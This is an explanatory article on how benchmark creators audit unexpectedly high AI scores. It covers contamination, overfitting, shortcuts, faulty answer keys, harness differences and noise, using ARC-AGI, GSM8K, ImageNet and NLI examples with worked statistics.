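# When a benchmark looks solved: how its creators test whether a high score reflects progress or a flawed test

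## What can lie behind an unexpectedly high score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and policymakers use them to judge how quickly the field is moving. Now and then a benchmark goes from very hard to nearly solved within months. On ARC-AGI-2, a collection of visual puzzles, the best systems scored 3% in May 2025 (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2*, 2026). By April 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached roughly 85%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that figure but leaves open whether models had become better at abstract reasoning or better at this benchmark's particular structure. The people who run a benchmark try to answer such questions with an audit, a systematic check, after publication, of its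 tasks, answers, grader and results.

### The parts of a benchmark

The tasks are the questions or problems, and the answer key holds the reference answers. A grader determines whether a response counts as correct. It may be a program that compares the response with the key, a second AI model or a person. In coding benchmarks it is usually a set of software tests, since many programs can solve the same problem. The harness is the software between the model and the tasks. It presents each task, stores the model's notes or state, and passes on the model's actions.

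Some creators also publish only part of their tasks for researchers to practise on, and keep a held-out set private so that nobody can train or tune a system on it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and found that only four had private test data.

A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates strong systems. Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by dividing the gap between the highest and fifth-highest scores by the gap's standard error, which is how much it would typically vary by chance. They convert the result, R, into an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the top scores become impossible to tell apart. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation.

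That count depends on how Akhtar and colleagues chose to calculate the standard error. The usual formula for a score s on n tasks is √(s(1−s)/n), but they replace n with its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the comparison. For a benchmark of 400 tasks whose first- and fifth-ranked systems score 95% and 92%, this gives an index of 0.86, which they class as high. Using the plain n gives 0.05, which they class as low. In their sensitivity test, switching to the plain n hardly changed the ranking of benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same category.

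Five models all stuck at 40% would also get a high index. Akhtar and colleagues call that stagnation and use "saturation" only for scores clustered near the ceiling. They don't consider saturation a fault in itself, because if the benchmark was a valid test, it means that models can now do the task.

### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019 to test how well a system reasons about unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded in 2024, now runs the series. Each task in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns each input grid into its output grid.

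ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* gives a very simple example of a task. Three 2×2 input grids each contain one coloured cell and three empty ones. In the matching outputs, that colour fills all four cells. The solver then receives a fourth input, where the coloured cell has a new colour and is in a new corner, and must return a grid filled with that colour. Real tasks work the same way but are harder, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. An answer must match the correct grid exactly in shape, colour and position, and the solver has two attempts at each test input. At least two untrained members of the public solved each task in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation sets.

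ARC-AGI-1 has 400 public training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks, 100 semi-private tasks and 100 private ones. ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 training tasks and 120 tasks in each of its public, semi-private and private evaluation sets. ARC Prize has a semi-private set because testing a commercial model requires sending the tasks to the company's servers, and the company could in principle keep them. ARC Prize requires providers to agree to retain no data, but acknowledges that some tasks may still leak over time. Only a few trusted parties have access to the private set, which ARC Prize uses to score its competition.

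### Rival explanations for a jump

The simplest explanation is greater ability. A model that has learned to infer rules from examples should do about as well on new tasks of the same difficulty and improve on other work that calls for the same skill.

Contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in a model's training data, lets the model recall answers it appears to work out. Most developers do not track or disclose it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Reworded copies can also contaminate training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the open training data of the language model Olmo 3 for items that are worded differently from a test item but teach its solution. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Standard contamination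 filters, used together, removed 0.6% of the duplicate pairs.

They then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the tasks in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose as much on the half left out of training. An auditor therefore can't rule out contamination just because a model scores well on unseen tasks from the same benchmark. Accuracy on a related benchmark of detective puzzles stayed flat, but the model was near chance on it to begin with, so this is weak evidence that nothing carried over.

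Overfitting means doing well on a benchmark through features particular to it, without the general ability it is meant to measure. It can happen even if no individual task has leaked. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) suspect overfitting in both grid benchmarks. When they tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its reasoning called 3 green and 6 magenta, which is correct in ARC's colour scheme, although the harness had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's training data evidently included a good deal of ARC material. Feedback from scores can have a similar effect. Four competitions between 2020 and 2024 reused the same 100 private ARC-AGI-1 tasks and disclosed an estimated 10,000 scores, each of which gave entrants a small hint about what worked on the hidden tasks.

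A shortcut is a way of getting the right answer without using the ability the task is meant to test. In the 2020 ARC competition, the best single entry solved 20% of the private tasks, but all the entries combined solved 49%, mostly through variants of brute-force search over candidate programs. Chollet and colleagues concluded that nearly half of those tasks might be solvable with computing power alone.

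Models do not always use a shortcut that a test makes available. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) studied a test in which a model picks the meaning of a word in context from a list of dictionary senses. The list put the most common sense first, so always choosing the first option scored 61.6%. When the options were shuffled, that strategy scored 25.2%, while the average score of five strong model configurations fell by only 0.23 points.

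Faulty answer keys and graders can raise or lower a score. In the same study, three lexicographers reviewed disputed items and changed 211 labels among the 4,861 items that remained. Under the new labels, GPT-5.5's score rose from 91.8% to 95.6% with its answers unchanged, as 190 answers went from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong. A model that had memorised the old key would have scored lower. GPT-5.5 had helped to select the items for review, which might have favoured it, but Claude Fable 5, released after that selection, showed much the same pattern, with 177 answers becoming right and 17 becoming wrong.

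Wrong labels also limit the score that a perfect solver could reach. Under the old key, that limit was at most 95.7% if the lexicographers were right. A system that scored 98% would have had to reproduce more than 110 wrong labels, which it would be unlikely to do through good reasoning. Some graders also pass bad work, and others reject good work, as OpenAI found with the tests in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

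A high score may also come from changed test conditions, so two scores on the same benchmark may in effect come from different tests. OpenAI's o3 preview scored 76% or 88% on ARC-AGI-1 depending on how much computing it used. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that the model's best score on ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grid puzzles with interactive games, was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

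Finally, a high score may be partly luck. On 100 tasks, a system that solves half on average has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If 100 equally good systems entered and their errors were independent, the best would score around 62% and top the leaderboard. Real entries borrow from each other and fail on the same tasks, which reduces the effect but does not eliminate it. ARC Prize publishes a single run per model configuration rather than an average over several. Its researchers generally treat ARC-AGI-2 scores below 5% as noise.

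These explanations differ in what they predict once the auditor looks beyond the original score.

| Explanation | Unseen tasks | Altered variants | Tasks with wrong keys | Outside the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater ability | Gain holds at equal difficulty | Gain holds | Model gives the true answer and loses the point | Related work improves |
| Contamination | Gain shrinks, though reworded copies can lift unseen tasks too | Gain shrinks, most of all where the right answer changes | Model repeats the wrong answer | Little improvement, with exceptions |
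| Overfitting to a task family | Gain holds within the same format | Gain survives small changes and shrinks when the format changes | Model may share the key's habitual errors | Little improvement |
| Shortcut | Gain holds while the cue is present | Gain shrinks without the cue | Model matches the key only where the cue points to it | Little improvement |
| Faulty key or grader | Gain holds under the same faulty marking | Gain holds under the same faulty marking | Score moves when the marking changes | No improvement under sound marking |
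| Changed test conditions | Gain holds only under the new conditions | Gain holds only under the new conditions | No particular pattern | Improvement where the same setup is available |
| Noise or picking the best | Score falls back towards the average | Score falls back towards the average | No particular pattern | No improvement |

No single test in the table distinguishes between all the explanations. Fresh tasks in the same format do not distinguish between ability, overfitting and shortcuts. Errors in the answer key are a good way to detect memorised answers, but only on benchmarks that have enough errors.

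### Why "breakthrough or flaw" is often a false choice

Chollet and colleagues hold that reasoning models represent genuine progress and that they also overfit ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. On their account, the progress helps explain the overfitting. Earlier systems could do little with public puzzles except memorise them, which did not help on private ones. Newer models can adapt to tasks somewhat removed from what they know, so wide exposure to public ARC puzzles now helps them solve similar private puzzles. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure how large this effect is.

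In the Olmo 3 experiments, training on reworded MBPP problems raised accuracy by 8.7 points on the problems it covered and by 7.2 points on the ones it did not. It also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a separate set of Python problems, from 55.3% to 67.0%. This training was contamination by any ordinary definition, but the model seems to have learned some programming from it. Spiesberger and colleagues call such gains confounded and warn against treating them as illusory.

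The auditor therefore has to estimate how much of a gain each cause explains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model scores 80% where its predecessor scored 30%. The new model scores 70% on fresh tasks of equal difficulty and 60% on versions of those tasks without a suspected cue, while the predecessor scores 30% on both. Of the 50-point gain, about 10 points depended on exposure to the original tasks and another 10 on the cue. Ability explains at most the remaining 30 points, and overfitting to the format could account for some of those. This subtraction is rough because the causes interact. For example, a model may use a cue only on tasks that it cannot otherwise solve, so the best available estimate is often a range.

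### The order of checks

Auditors read the records first because this takes almost no effort. They check whether both scores came from the same harness, with the same computing budget and number of attempts, and whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. Comparing seen with unseen tasks takes little more than another run, provided that a held-out set already exists. Altered variants take more work, since someone has to write them and confirm that they are as hard as the originals. Rechecking the answer key requires experts, often several per item. In coding benchmarks, engineers may have to read the tests task by task and search the models' solutions for memorised passages. An auditor can then try to build a program that scores well without doing the task. Evidence from outside the benchmark usually comes last, because it requires other tests or records of real work, and those need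 checking too.

This order saves money, but it also matters because the later checks are hard to interpret until the earlier ones are done. A drop in score on altered tasks means little if they ran in a different harness, and a model marked wrong on a variant may have been right if nobody has checked the variant's answer key. A cheap check can sometimes explain most of a jump in score and save the cost of the remaining checks. But several causes can act at once, so finding one is not by itself a reason to stop.

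## Comparing scores on seen and unseen tasks

If a score depends on earlier exposure to the tasks, it should fall on tasks that no system has seen. To check this, the auditor runs the same systems on seen and unseen tasks under the same conditions and tests whether the scores differ.

The two sets must also be equally hard, which is difficult to arrange. The simplest way is to split one pool of tasks at random and keep half of it private from the start, but few benchmarks have such a reserve. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) knew of none for either of the two image benchmarks they retested in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* Without a reserve, someone has to write new tasks to the original specification or take them from a source that keeps producing them, such as an annual contest. People then try both sets, and the auditor drops or reweights tasks until they find the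 sets about equally hard.

### Testing the gap on ARC-AGI-1

In 2024 ARC Prize opened a leaderboard for systems that use commercial models, and created the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 to verify their scores. *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports the results of five systems on both the public and the semi-private tasks. Three are commercial models with a simple prompt. The fourth, icecuber, is the brute-force search program that won the 2020 competition. For the fifth, Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at Redwood Research, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write thousands of candidate Python programs per task and selected among those that reproduced the task's examples.

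For scores p₁ and p₂ on n₁ and n₂ tasks, the standard error of the gap is √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂). For icecuber, which scored 39% on 400 public tasks and 17% on 100 semi-private tasks, this is √(0.39 × 0.61/400 + 0.17 × 0.83/100) = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points. If a system were equally good at both kinds of task, the gap would exceed about two standard errors less than 5% of the time.

| System | Public (400 tasks) | Semi-private (100 tasks) | Gap in points | Standard error | Gap ÷ standard error |
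|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| icecuber | 39% | 17% | 22 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Claude 3.5 | 21% | 14% | 7 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 4 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 42% | 43% | −1 | 5.5 | −0.2 |

Only icecuber's gap is clearly larger than noise. The 95% interval for Claude 3.5 runs from −1 to 15 points, so the data are consistent with either no drop or a large one. Greenblatt's interval runs from −12 to 10, so the nearly equal scores are weaker evidence against overfitting than they seem. The three commercial models all scored lower on the semi-private tasks, but they took the same 100 tasks, and a sample that happened to be hard would have lowered all three scores.

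Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller set, so adding public tasks would barely help. For a system that scores around 70%, each set would need about 1,300 tasks to give the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points.

ARC Prize listed four possible causes for the gaps: small samples, contamination, overfitting to the public examples and uncalibrated difficulty. It thought the public set was probably easier. But a difference in difficulty that affected all systems equally would have lowered Greenblatt's score too. Greenblatt's gap and icecuber's differ by 23 points, with a standard error of about 7, so part of icecuber's drop must be specific to that system. Its design may have suited the public tasks, or the semi-private tasks may be unusually hard to solve by brute-force search, but these scores aren't enough to tell which.

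Greenblatt's scores also show why the setups must match. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Greenblatt reports a higher public score, 50%, on 100 randomly chosen tasks, using about 8,000 programs per task and three attempts at an answer. According to ARC Prize, the 43% on the semi-private set came from 2,048 programs per task. Comparing the two scores would suggest a 7-point drop on unseen tasks, but much of the difference could come from the smaller search.

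For the rest of that year, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues treated a score as overfit if the gap between the public and semi-private results exceeded 10 points (*ARC Prize 2024*, 2024). Ten points is roughly 1.8 standard errors for a system that solves about half the tasks. Ekin Akyürek's team entered a system that trains a model further on each task's examples. It scored 62.8% on the public tasks and 47.5% on the semi-private ones, a gap of 15.3 points, so its score counted as overfit. Jeremy Berman's entry scored 58.5% and 53.6%, and its gap of 4.9 points was within the limit.

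### When the new set is harder

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and for about a decade researchers measured progress in image recognition by accuracy on it. Recht and colleagues wanted to know whether reusing the same test images for so long had tuned the models to them. They collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the original source, and from a similar period, following the original process as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs. With so many images, chance could explain only a point or two of the drop.

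Recht and colleagues split the drop into sampling error, an adaptivity gap (how much tuning to the old images had inflated the old scores), and a distribution gap (how much harder the new images were). Nobody can tell the two gaps apart from a single model's scores, so they tested models from a whole decade. If tuning had caused the drop, the later models should have lost more, because they came out of more rounds of it. The later models lost slightly less. Each additional point on the old images went with about 1.1 additional points on the new ones, and the ranking of models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were harder.

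This was odd, because they had tried to match the difficulty. About ten paid workers had judged whether each image showed the object in its label, and they used the share who agreed to measure how clear the image was. The distribution of these shares was much the same in the new set as in the old one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found the problem in this step (*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, 2020). An image that only 60% of people would accept will sometimes get nine votes out of ten. ImageNet's creators had already filtered out most unclear images, but the new Flickr pool still contained many. A Flickr image with nine votes was therefore more likely than an ImageNet image with nine votes to be an unclear image that had got extra votes by chance.

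In Engstrom and colleagues' simplified model, matching with n workers per image produces a new set in which a fraction n/(n + c) of the images have the intended clarity and the rest are no clearer than the unfiltered pool. The constant c depends on how clarity varies in the pool. With c = 4, ten workers leave 29% of the new set effectively unfiltered, and 40 workers leave 9%.

The researchers then had 40 workers judge each image again. In the original data, the new images had looked slightly clearer than the old ones, with average agreement of 73% against 71%. In the new judgments they looked less clear, at 81% against 85%. Correcting for this reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points (±1.0) to 3.6 (±1.5), so the selection of images explained about 70% of the drop. The rest could come from overfitting or another difference between the images.

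This bias arises when an auditor uses noisy measurements of difficulty to match tasks from two pools. Randomly splitting one pool avoids it. An auditor who has to match tasks should measure their difficulty again with new solvers after choosing them.

### Separating difficulty from exposure

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did more to match difficulty. To test for overfitting to GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems from 2021, they hired people to write a new counterpart, GSM1k, without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that took the same number of steps. A second person then solved each new problem without seeing the answer. The team discarded problems where the two answers differed, which left 1,419 of 2,108. After another review,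 the team chose 1,205 whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems. When shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predated both sets, so any gap in their scores would have come from a difference in difficulty. Each model scored about the same on both sets.

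Some newer models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k. The scores of the strongest models of the time dropped very little. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had memorised some of it. But even Phi-2, which scored 6 points lower, solved over half of the new problems.

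GSM8K's exposure has since become much more obvious. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an experiment in which ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from Baidu, answers a test question and then keeps writing. The model reproduces 80% of the GSM8K test set this way, questions and answers word for word. It scores 91% on GSM8K, but only 17% if every reproduced problem counts as wrong. The 17% is a lower bound, since the model could presumably solve many of those problems without having memorised them, and testing it on new problems would show how many.

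The score gap of a model known to be clean can also serve as a baseline to subtract. *CoEval* (2026) trained a small model to memorise 200 public science questions. The model then scored 100% on those questions and 74% on 100 fresh ones, a gap of 26 points. Before this training, it had scored 62.5% and 53%, so the fresh questions were about 10 points harder for it. Subtracting this difference leaves about 16 points for memorisation, with a standard error of about 7.5 if the errors are independent. As with Olmo 3, the training also helped on unseen questions, raising the score from 53% to 74%. The whole of that rise counts as ability in this comparison.

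Human scores may not be a reliable guide to how hard a task is for a model. In *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared the average marks of human candidates with those of eight models on 18 Vietnamese school-leaving exams and found no significant correlation for any model. The human candidates did worst on the 2025 mathematics exam, averaging 4.8 out of 10, but Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, got full marks. These comparisons are across subjects, and people and models may agree more about which tasks are hard within a single subject. Still, an auditor who uses human solvers to compare difficulty should also test a model that has not seen the benchmark, if one is available.

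### New contests and newly dated tasks

Annual contests provide free new tasks, and their dates show which models could have trained on them. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of two American mathematics contests, AIME and HMMT. It used human results to adjust for changes in difficulty, assuming that a model should match about the same human percentile in both years. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than expected from their 2025 results, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, which is less well known and so less likely to be in training data.

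Each of these contests has only 30 problems. Balunovic and colleagues ran every problem four times and counted all 120 answers in their confidence intervals. That is reasonable for estimating how a model would do on the same problems again, but more runs do not add more problems. For a model that solves 80% of problems, the gap between two sets of 30 has a standard error of around 10 points. An excess of 10 to 20 points is therefore inconclusive for any one model, while 40 points is hard to explain by chance. Similar versions of eight AIME 2025 problems were also already online, so the new problems were not entirely new.

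Models may do worse on new problems for reasons other than not having memorised the answers. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that one reasoning model solved 58.5% of AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 36.7% of those from 2025, which came out after its training cutoff. The model finished its reasoning on 62% of the old problems and 37% of the new ones. When it finished, it was right 90% of the time on old problems and every time on new ones. It also gave some right answers to old problems without finishing, probably from memory, but these account for only 2.5 points of the 22-point gap. The paper attributes the rest to the new problems being harder or less familiar. Memory may still have helped the model finish old problems, since partly remembering a solution could shorten its reasoning.

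Nguyen and colleagues made a similar comparison with the Vietnamese exams of 2025 and 2026. The format stayed the same but the difficulty changed a great deal. In economics and law, a mark of 6 out of 10 placed a candidate above 8% of others in 2025 and 74% in 2026. After adjusting for candidates' marks, the researchers found that the models did not do detectably worse on the new exams across ten subjects. They treat this as a null result rather than proof that the models had not seen the 2025 exams. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 averaged over 9.6 out of 10, so having seen the exams could have added little to their marks.

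A neater way to control for difficulty is to give the same questions to models with different training cutoffs. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) uses forecasting questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fall before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff and after GPT-5.1's. Hard questions should have lowered both models' accuracy, but GPT-5.1's Brier score (the average squared error of its probabilities, so lower is better) was 0.068 worse than DeepSeek's. On questions from after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, with 0.21 against DeepSeek's 0.23. Together, these results point to leakage rather than to harder questions or a weaker model.

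It also matters whether the error bars measure variation between models or between questions. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, 28 models scored an average of 3.8 points lower on 30 public questions than on 112 held-out ones, with an interval of 1.5 to 6.3 points. That interval reflects only variation between models. If models tend to miss the same questions, the standard error from having so few public questions could be as large as 9.5 points. *AusClinBench* uses the result only to show that the public questions were not easier for the models, and does not call it a contamination test.

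If a model scores very highly on new tasks, the auditor may not need to compare its scores on seen and unseen tasks. The six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad came out after the training cutoffs of all five models in the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), and one of them, Claude Fable 5, earned full marks. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system based on Nvidia's Nemotron that officially entered the contest. The contest's graders gave it 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for a gold medal. A year earlier, the best of the six models that Balunovic and colleagues tested had scored 16. The setups differ, but models can't recall solutions to problems that did not exist when their training ended.

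However, *ScienceArena* (2026) notes that a model's release date does not establish which revision an auditor later tested. An early release also does not prove that the problems were missing from the model's training data. *ScienceArena* identifies only one narrow comparison in its science olympiad results that release dates support. The stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in June 2025, a few weeks before that year's chemistry and physics olympiads, and scored just above the gold-medal level on both theory exams.

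### How a held-out set wears out

Repeated scoring can make a test set less reliable even if nobody has read it, as may have happened with ARC-AGI-1's private tasks. An entrant can try two versions of a program, keep the one that scores higher, and repeat. Only part of the improvement will be real, because the program will also come to fit the peculiarities of those tasks. An entrant could also have the program answer only one type of puzzle, such as those with an output grid smaller than the input, and learn from the score how many it solved. The ImageNet results suggest that this kind of overfitting can build up slowly, since a decade of tuning on the same images produced at most a few points of it on average.

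Zhang and colleagues held back some finished GSM1k problems in case the others leaked during tests of commercial models. If a company had trained on the problems it received, its model should do better on those than on the ones held back.

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* describes its main defences. ARC Prize relies on no-retention agreements, limits the number of systems it tests, and keeps web search off during tests because a search query could put a task on the web. It also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores, and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year so that the main comparisons move to fresh tasks.

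The no-retention rule can affect the comparison. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports that a solver scored 76.1% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $19.69 per task, and 72.9% on the semi-private ones at $38.99. The rule reduced the solver's accuracy and changed its costs, so the two scores come from somewhat different setups. The gap between the scores is also only 0.6 standard errors.

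Before accepting a new score from an outside entrant, ARC Prize checks that the public and semi-private results agree to within 10 points for ARC-AGI-1, 3 for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3. The ARC-AGI-2 limit is stricter because ARC Prize calibrated those sets with controlled human testing, but 3 points is still very tight for sets of 120 tasks. If the tasks were random draws from one pool, the gap between the two results for a system that scores around 75% would have a standard error of 5.6 points, and a system that had seen neither set would exceed the limit about 59% of the time. Matching the sets carefully by difficulty reduces this variation, but it would have to remove most of it for the limit to work well. Chollet and colleagues report that between two and ten people attempted each ARC-AGI-2 task, which gives only a rough estimate of any one task's difficulty.

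A shrinking gap between public and semi-private scores can be a sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked. Anyone can train on the public tasks, so models may have an advantage on them that they lack on the semi-private ones. If the semi-private tasks leak, that advantage disappears. In a hypothetical example, one generation of models scores 80% on public tasks and 70% on semi-private ones, and the next scores 86% and 85%. Both sets may now be in the training data, even though the smaller gap makes it look as if overfitting has gone away.

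The gap between the two scores can also shrink without a leak, because both are approaching 100% or because a better model is catching up on the harder set. On ARC-AGI-3, a leak would widen the gap, because the semi-private games are easier than the public ones and models should score higher on them to begin with. To check for a leak, the auditor can test the model on newly written tasks that are as difficult as the semi-private ones. If it does much worse on the new tasks, a leak is likely.

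### Overfitting to the whole task family

Even a perfectly secret held-out set cannot detect overfitting to the type of task it contains. If the hidden and public tasks come from the same distribution, training that makes a model better at the public type also makes it better at the hidden type. Chollet and colleagues describe how, by 2024, researchers could train on a public collection of 400,000 additional ARC-like tasks, or use a program that generates endless variations of the 400 training tasks. A model trained on enough of these could learn the kinds of rules that puzzle-writers tend to use and do equally well on public and private puzzles, even if it could not infer rules in any other format. ARC Prize suspects that something like this has happened with both of its grid benchmarks.

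Using newer tasks doesn't solve the problem either. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) tests coding agents on recently reported software issues. Agents resolved 22.96% of issues from projects that also appear in the older benchmark SWE-bench, and 18.89% of issues from other projects. All the issues were new, but the models may have known the SWE-bench projects better, or those projects' issues may have been easier. Auditors have to change the tasks themselves to distinguish general ability from familiarity with a type of task.

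## Changing the tasks to expose shortcuts

A model might answer questions about a passage by finding the sentence that shares the most words with the question. New questions written in the same way would probably not expose this shortcut, but altered questions might. An auditor can hide part of the input to see whether the answer is still easy to guess, change surface details without changing the method needed to solve the problem, or add irrelevant material.

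### Hiding part of the input

The auditor removes something a solver should need, such as the passage a question is about, and has a model answer from what is left. If the model scores much higher than it would by always giving the most common answer, the remaining text contains clues to some of the answers. Researchers call the model's score on this reduced input a partial-input baseline.

The best-known example comes from natural language inference, where a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first (the premise) makes the second (the hypothesis) true, false or neither. Crowd workers built SNLI, a large dataset for this task, by writing one hypothesis of each kind for a given premise. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The classifier got 67% of SNLI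 right, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of text, it got about 53%, compared with 35%.

The workers' habits explain much of this. They often wrote false hypotheses by using a negation, and ones that might or might not be true by adding a reason or purpose. The instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true hypothesis, and words like "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of that label.

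Gururangan and colleagues then split the test items into easy ones, which their classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three inference models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items, 72.7% on the hard ones, and 86.5% overall. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. But a system that used only the classifier's cues would have scored zero on the hard items. If the two groups were otherwise equally difficult, the cues raised the model's overall score by at most 14 points.

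Deleting the easy items can replace one shortcut with another. If an auditor removes every false hypothesis that contains "no", the word becomes a sign that the hypothesis is not false. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak et al., 2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and argued that the result of such a test should be reported for every new dataset. On six of the ten, a model given only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label, according to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019).

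Data written by language models contains similar clues. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers trained on hypotheses written by GPT-4 also worked on the human-written hypotheses in SNLI. A simple word-based classifier scored 64%, and BERT, a neural language model, scored 72%. An auditor should therefore use the strongest partial-input solver available, because a weak one may miss cues that the tested model can use.

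A partial-input baseline shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a particular model uses it. In the word-sense test described earlier, for example, the strong models hardly relied on the order of the options.

### Changing surface details

To test whether a model depends on the exact wording of a problem, an auditor can turn the problem into a template. The auditor marks the names and numbers that could change without affecting the method, sets the allowed values for each, generates new versions and computes their answers. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) did this for 100 problems from GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems discussed above. They made 50 versions of each and tested 25 models.

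GSM-Symbolic also includes versions of its problems with extra conditions. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The harder version adds a third price and a discount for large bills. Another set, called NoOp, adds a statement that doesn't affect the answer.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant statement |
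|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Most models did somewhat worse with new names and numbers, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the results as a sign that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically. The results on problems with extra conditions are weak evidence for this, since extra conditions make the problems harder for anyone.

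Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that a score on 100 problems is too noisy to support the claim about names and numbers. In their test, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. Two of these four results are also doubtful because of what looks like a copying error in the published table, where the base Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b models each have exactly the same score on the new versions as their instruction-tuned counterparts.

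Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the 50 new sets with the original score as if that score were exact, which makes even small differences statistically significant. Ivanova and colleagues ignored that the new versions come from the same problems, which makes real differences harder to detect. A middle way is to treat the original set as a 51st version of the same 100 problems. If nothing distinguishes it from the others, its score should usually fall within two standard deviations of their average. For Gemma2-9b-it, the new sets average 79.1% with a standard deviation of 3.0 points, so the original score of 87% is 2.6 standard deviations above average. GPT-4o's original score is almost the same as its average on the new sets.

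Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and gave each problem its own baseline difficulty in the analysis. They found a statistically significant change in eight models, before any correction for the number tested.

The other main objection is that the new versions are harder. In the one template that Mirzadeh and colleagues printed in full, the original problem has 62 toys, but the new versions have between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three of the problem's calculations right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges, and 86.6% with more realistic ones. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost overall, although it comes from a single template. Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the numbers are larger across the dataset. When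 they controlled for this, the change in score was no longer significant in four of the eight models, though it may not have been zero.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that anyone who understands a school problem will solve it whatever the names are, so the variation is itself evidence against the models. Ivanova and colleagues point out that people also make slips, such as miscopying a number.

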